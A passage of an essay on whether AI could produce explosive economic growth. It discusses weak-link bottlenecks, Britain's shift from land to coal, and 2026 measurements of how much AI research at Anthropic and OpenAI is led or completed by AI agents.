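| 50 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
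| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, which is why weak links can delay an explosion for a long time. But the table also shows that an economy with weak links can still change enormously. If machines took over 90 tasks over 50 years and the workers moved, output would grow by an average of 9.6% a year. This is less than a third of Davidson's threshold, but about three times the recent growth rate of the world economy.

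Jones and Tonetti studied automation in the United States since 1950 and found that machines' productivity at a given task had improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Most growth came from moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but existing machines had kept improving, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

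They then projected the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but growth still reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates at the unusually fast pace of the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. The infinity shouldn't be taken literally, any more than Roodman's, but it is striking that two economists known for stressing bottlenecks get explosive growth within about 35 years by changing one assumption.

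The projections also depend on Jones and Tonetti's estimates of which tasks firms had automated in each year. They made these estimates with ChatGPT's research tool and call the measurement "heroic". They mark the paper as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fastest scenario, in which growth rises to 13% by 2040, is too slow. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because machines could take over tasks sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow for. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and people at AI companies to how seriously they take bottlenecks.

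Charles Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

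Davidson and Jones therefore agree about what would happen if machines could do everything, but not about how long the last tasks will take to automate or whether people will always keep some of them. Davidson mentions care work, which people may want a human to do however good the machines are. He thinks firms might reorganise their work to avoid such tasks. He puts the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half, though he had spent very little time on the question.

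The formula may exaggerate this kind of bottleneck because it treats the whole economy as one product that needs every task. A shortage of human nurses would limit hospitals, but it would not necessarily stop robots from building more power stations and laboratories. But if the scarce tasks are ones that every industry needs, such as obtaining permits or testing the safety of new materials, the formula would be about right.

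### When Britain stopped depending on land

Other inputs held back whole economies before labour did. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* uses the Industrial Revolution to test what happens when people find a way around such a limit. Before 1800, Britain depended on land for food, fodder for its working animals, and materials such as timber and wool. Nobody could make more land, so a growing population made it scarcer.

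Rents suggest that production in Britain came to depend less on land after 1750. In the data that Bouscasse and colleagues compiled, Britain's population, wages and stock of capital all grew quickly from that year. If production had still depended on land as much as before, landlords should have been able to charge far more for it, but rents stayed close to flat. For example, if landlords received 30% of national income, and output then tripled while total rent stayed the same, their share would fall to 10%, which would suggest that land had become much less of a constraint.

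The most likely explanation is coal. A mine can supply as much heat as a huge area of woodland. People in Britain had burned coal for heat for generations, and steam engines increasingly turned that heat into work that would otherwise have needed horses, and fields to feed them. Steam power also grew at about the right time. Imports could explain some of the change, because cotton and grain from abroad were grown on other countries' land.

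In the comparison with AI, labour takes the place of land. People can't quickly increase the number of workers, just as they couldn't increase the number of fields, but AI could end the scarcity of labour as coal ended the scarcity of land. Coal therefore seems a better precedent for Davidson's argument than electricity, because it did more than make people more productive.

Britain's experience is also a rather discouraging precedent for anyone who expects 30% growth. Britain escaped its oldest constraint, and on Crafts's figures growth nearly tripled over about a century, but only to 2.4% a year. A shortage of workers, the next constraint, may be one reason it didn't rise further. Machines that replaced workers could likewise leave the economy short of electricity, minerals or chip factories. The essay predicts that AI's growth will depend on such physical capital, which takes time to build,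 and that its effect will therefore be more gradual than in theories where software alone transforms everything.

Labour also has many more uses than farmland had. The key sign of the British transition was a steep fall in the share of income going to the scarce input, and no such fall has clearly appeared now. American workers' share of output is at a record low, but it has been falling slowly for 25 years.

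The essay suggests a narrower marker, labour costs as a share of the AI industry's sales, counting wages along its whole supply chain, from chips to electricity. Suppose sales rose from $100 billion to $400 billion while those wages rose from $40 billion to $60 billion. Labour's share would have fallen from 40% to 15%, and the industry could keep growing without many more people. If wages instead rose to $160 billion, the share would stay at 40% and AI would depend on labour as much as before. The author knows of no serious attempt to estimate this share. Measuring it would be useful because it doesn't require guessing what future AI will be able to do.

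### How much AI research does AI do?

Davidson's loop also requires machines that produce ideas. AI companies are a natural place to look for them, since their researchers have early access to the best models and much of their work is programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the extreme case, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help, recursive self-improvement. The company writes that it has not reached this point and that doing so is not inevitable.

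Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes a way to track AI's progress. It estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that the figure was 1% in March. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

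The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research and development in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model graded the results on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Near the top, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

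This measures who does the work, not how much faster the research goes. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. AI alone would then account for a factor of about 1.7. If these figures are roughly right, much of AI's benefit must come from work that people still lead. It would also help to have people check a sample of the grades, since Claude models graded Claude's importance.

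OpenAI instead measured how often AI agents succeed at tasks that researchers give them. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that its agents completed without help 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and 46% in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running finished models.

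OpenAI's earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains how the company had been measuring success. An AI system reviewed researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long a person would have needed for each task, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. So 46% is the success rate among tasks that researchers chose to hand over and whose outcome the system could judge, not the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. The rate could fall while agents improved if researchers began giving them harder tasks.

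Both companies' figures rose quickly in 2026, but agents still often needed human help. If a project needed one monitoring task and one piece of complex code, and the two outcomes were independent, agents would complete both unaided only about 20% of the time. In September OpenAI reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work, yet high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what they wrote. The company expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and, along with computing power, to become the important bottlenecks.

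That is close to what Jones and Tonetti would predict, though Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. The figures are good evidence that AI has begun to contribute heavily to its own development, but much weaker evidence about research in general, because developing a drug or a battery requires physical tests that software development mostly doesn't.

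### Did earlier inventions speed up invention too?

A sceptic could reply that earlier technologies also helped people invent. Steam engines powered better machine tools and led physicists to study heat. Computers let engineers test designs without building them, and the scientific method improved research in almost every field. Growth in the richest countries stayed near 2% a year for much of this time. Perhaps new research tools only made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and AI will do the same.

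Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, distinguish three kinds of invention by their effect on productivity. A light bulb raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it. An electric dynamo raises growth for longer because it prompts many further inventions. A microscope makes research more efficient, so it can raise growth for as long as people keep using it to discover things. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but they expect it to take a long time to spread through the economy, as earlier technologies did.

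Whether AI is only another microscope depends on which part of research it changes. In the simplest terms,

new ideas per year = *q* · *N*

where *N* is the number of researchers and *q* is how many ideas each one has in a year. Microscopes and computers raised *q*. A laboratory with ten scientists had little use for a thousand microscopes, so the benefit depended on how many scientists there were. An AI system that could do research alone would raise *N*, and a company could keep raising it by buying more computers. This is the difference that matters in Davidson's argument, and no earlier research tool had it.

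By this test, AI in 2026 is somewhere in between. It raises *q* a great deal in AI research, and where people only supervise, it is starting to act like additional researchers. But no part of the work that Anthropic measured ran without people, so the number of AI researchers Anthropic can usefully run still depends on how many people it has to direct them. The reply about steam and computing is therefore a good reason not to treat faster research as proof that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies, but it has much less bearing on what would happen if AI no longer needed people.

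In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics very gradually. But if AI eventually replaces human labour in most domains, he thinks the closest analogues would be the farming and industrial revolutions.

The two classes overlap more than this may suggest. Baily and colleagues list 16 examples of general-purpose technologies, including the domestication of plants, the factory system and the steam engine. A general-purpose technology can therefore bring a much larger change, though most of the 16 didn't. Garfinkel's condition is also weaker than the one for explosive growth. If machines did 90% of today's tasks, the other 10% might still limit growth, but nearly everyone would have to find different work, which would be a profound change however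 fast the economy grew.

### When to leave a reference class

Every new case differs from earlier ones somehow, so a difference justifies leaving a reference class only if it affects whatever produced the outcome in the earlier cases. Electricity's effects were slow to arrive because factories had to be redesigned, so a forecaster would have good reason to drop it as a guide to AI's speed if AI could do the redesigning itself.

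Von Foerster's population curve is an example of a reference class that people should have abandoned. It relied on richer societies having more surviving children, but birth rates in the richest countries had been falling since about 1880, so by 1960 there was already evidence that this link could change. Anyone who noticed had good reason to distrust the curve, even before world population departed from it. Investors who announced a new economy during the dotcom boom also had a causal story, but much less evidence that the old limits on profits had gone.

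A causal theory is also more convincing if it explains the old cases as well as the new one. Davidson's does this fairly well, since one mechanism accounts for both the acceleration before 1880 and the steady growth afterwards. It does less well at explaining why the Industrial Revolution happened faster than Roodman's model predicted, and Davidson accepts that other structural changes must have mattered.

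A forecaster can use more than one reference class. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will replace most labour by 2060 could use the farming and industrial revolutions as a guide to that scenario, and electricity and computing as a guide to the other 60%. They could also use different classes for different questions. Courts would probably take just as long to decide who is liable for a machine's mistake whether or not AI can do research, so past technologies remain a good guide to that delay.

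The weights should then change as evidence comes in. If AI companies kept increasing their output without hiring more researchers, and labour's share of costs along their supply chain fell steeply, the comparison with coal and land would deserve more weight. If their need for skilled people grew as fast as their sales, that would support the comparison with electricity.
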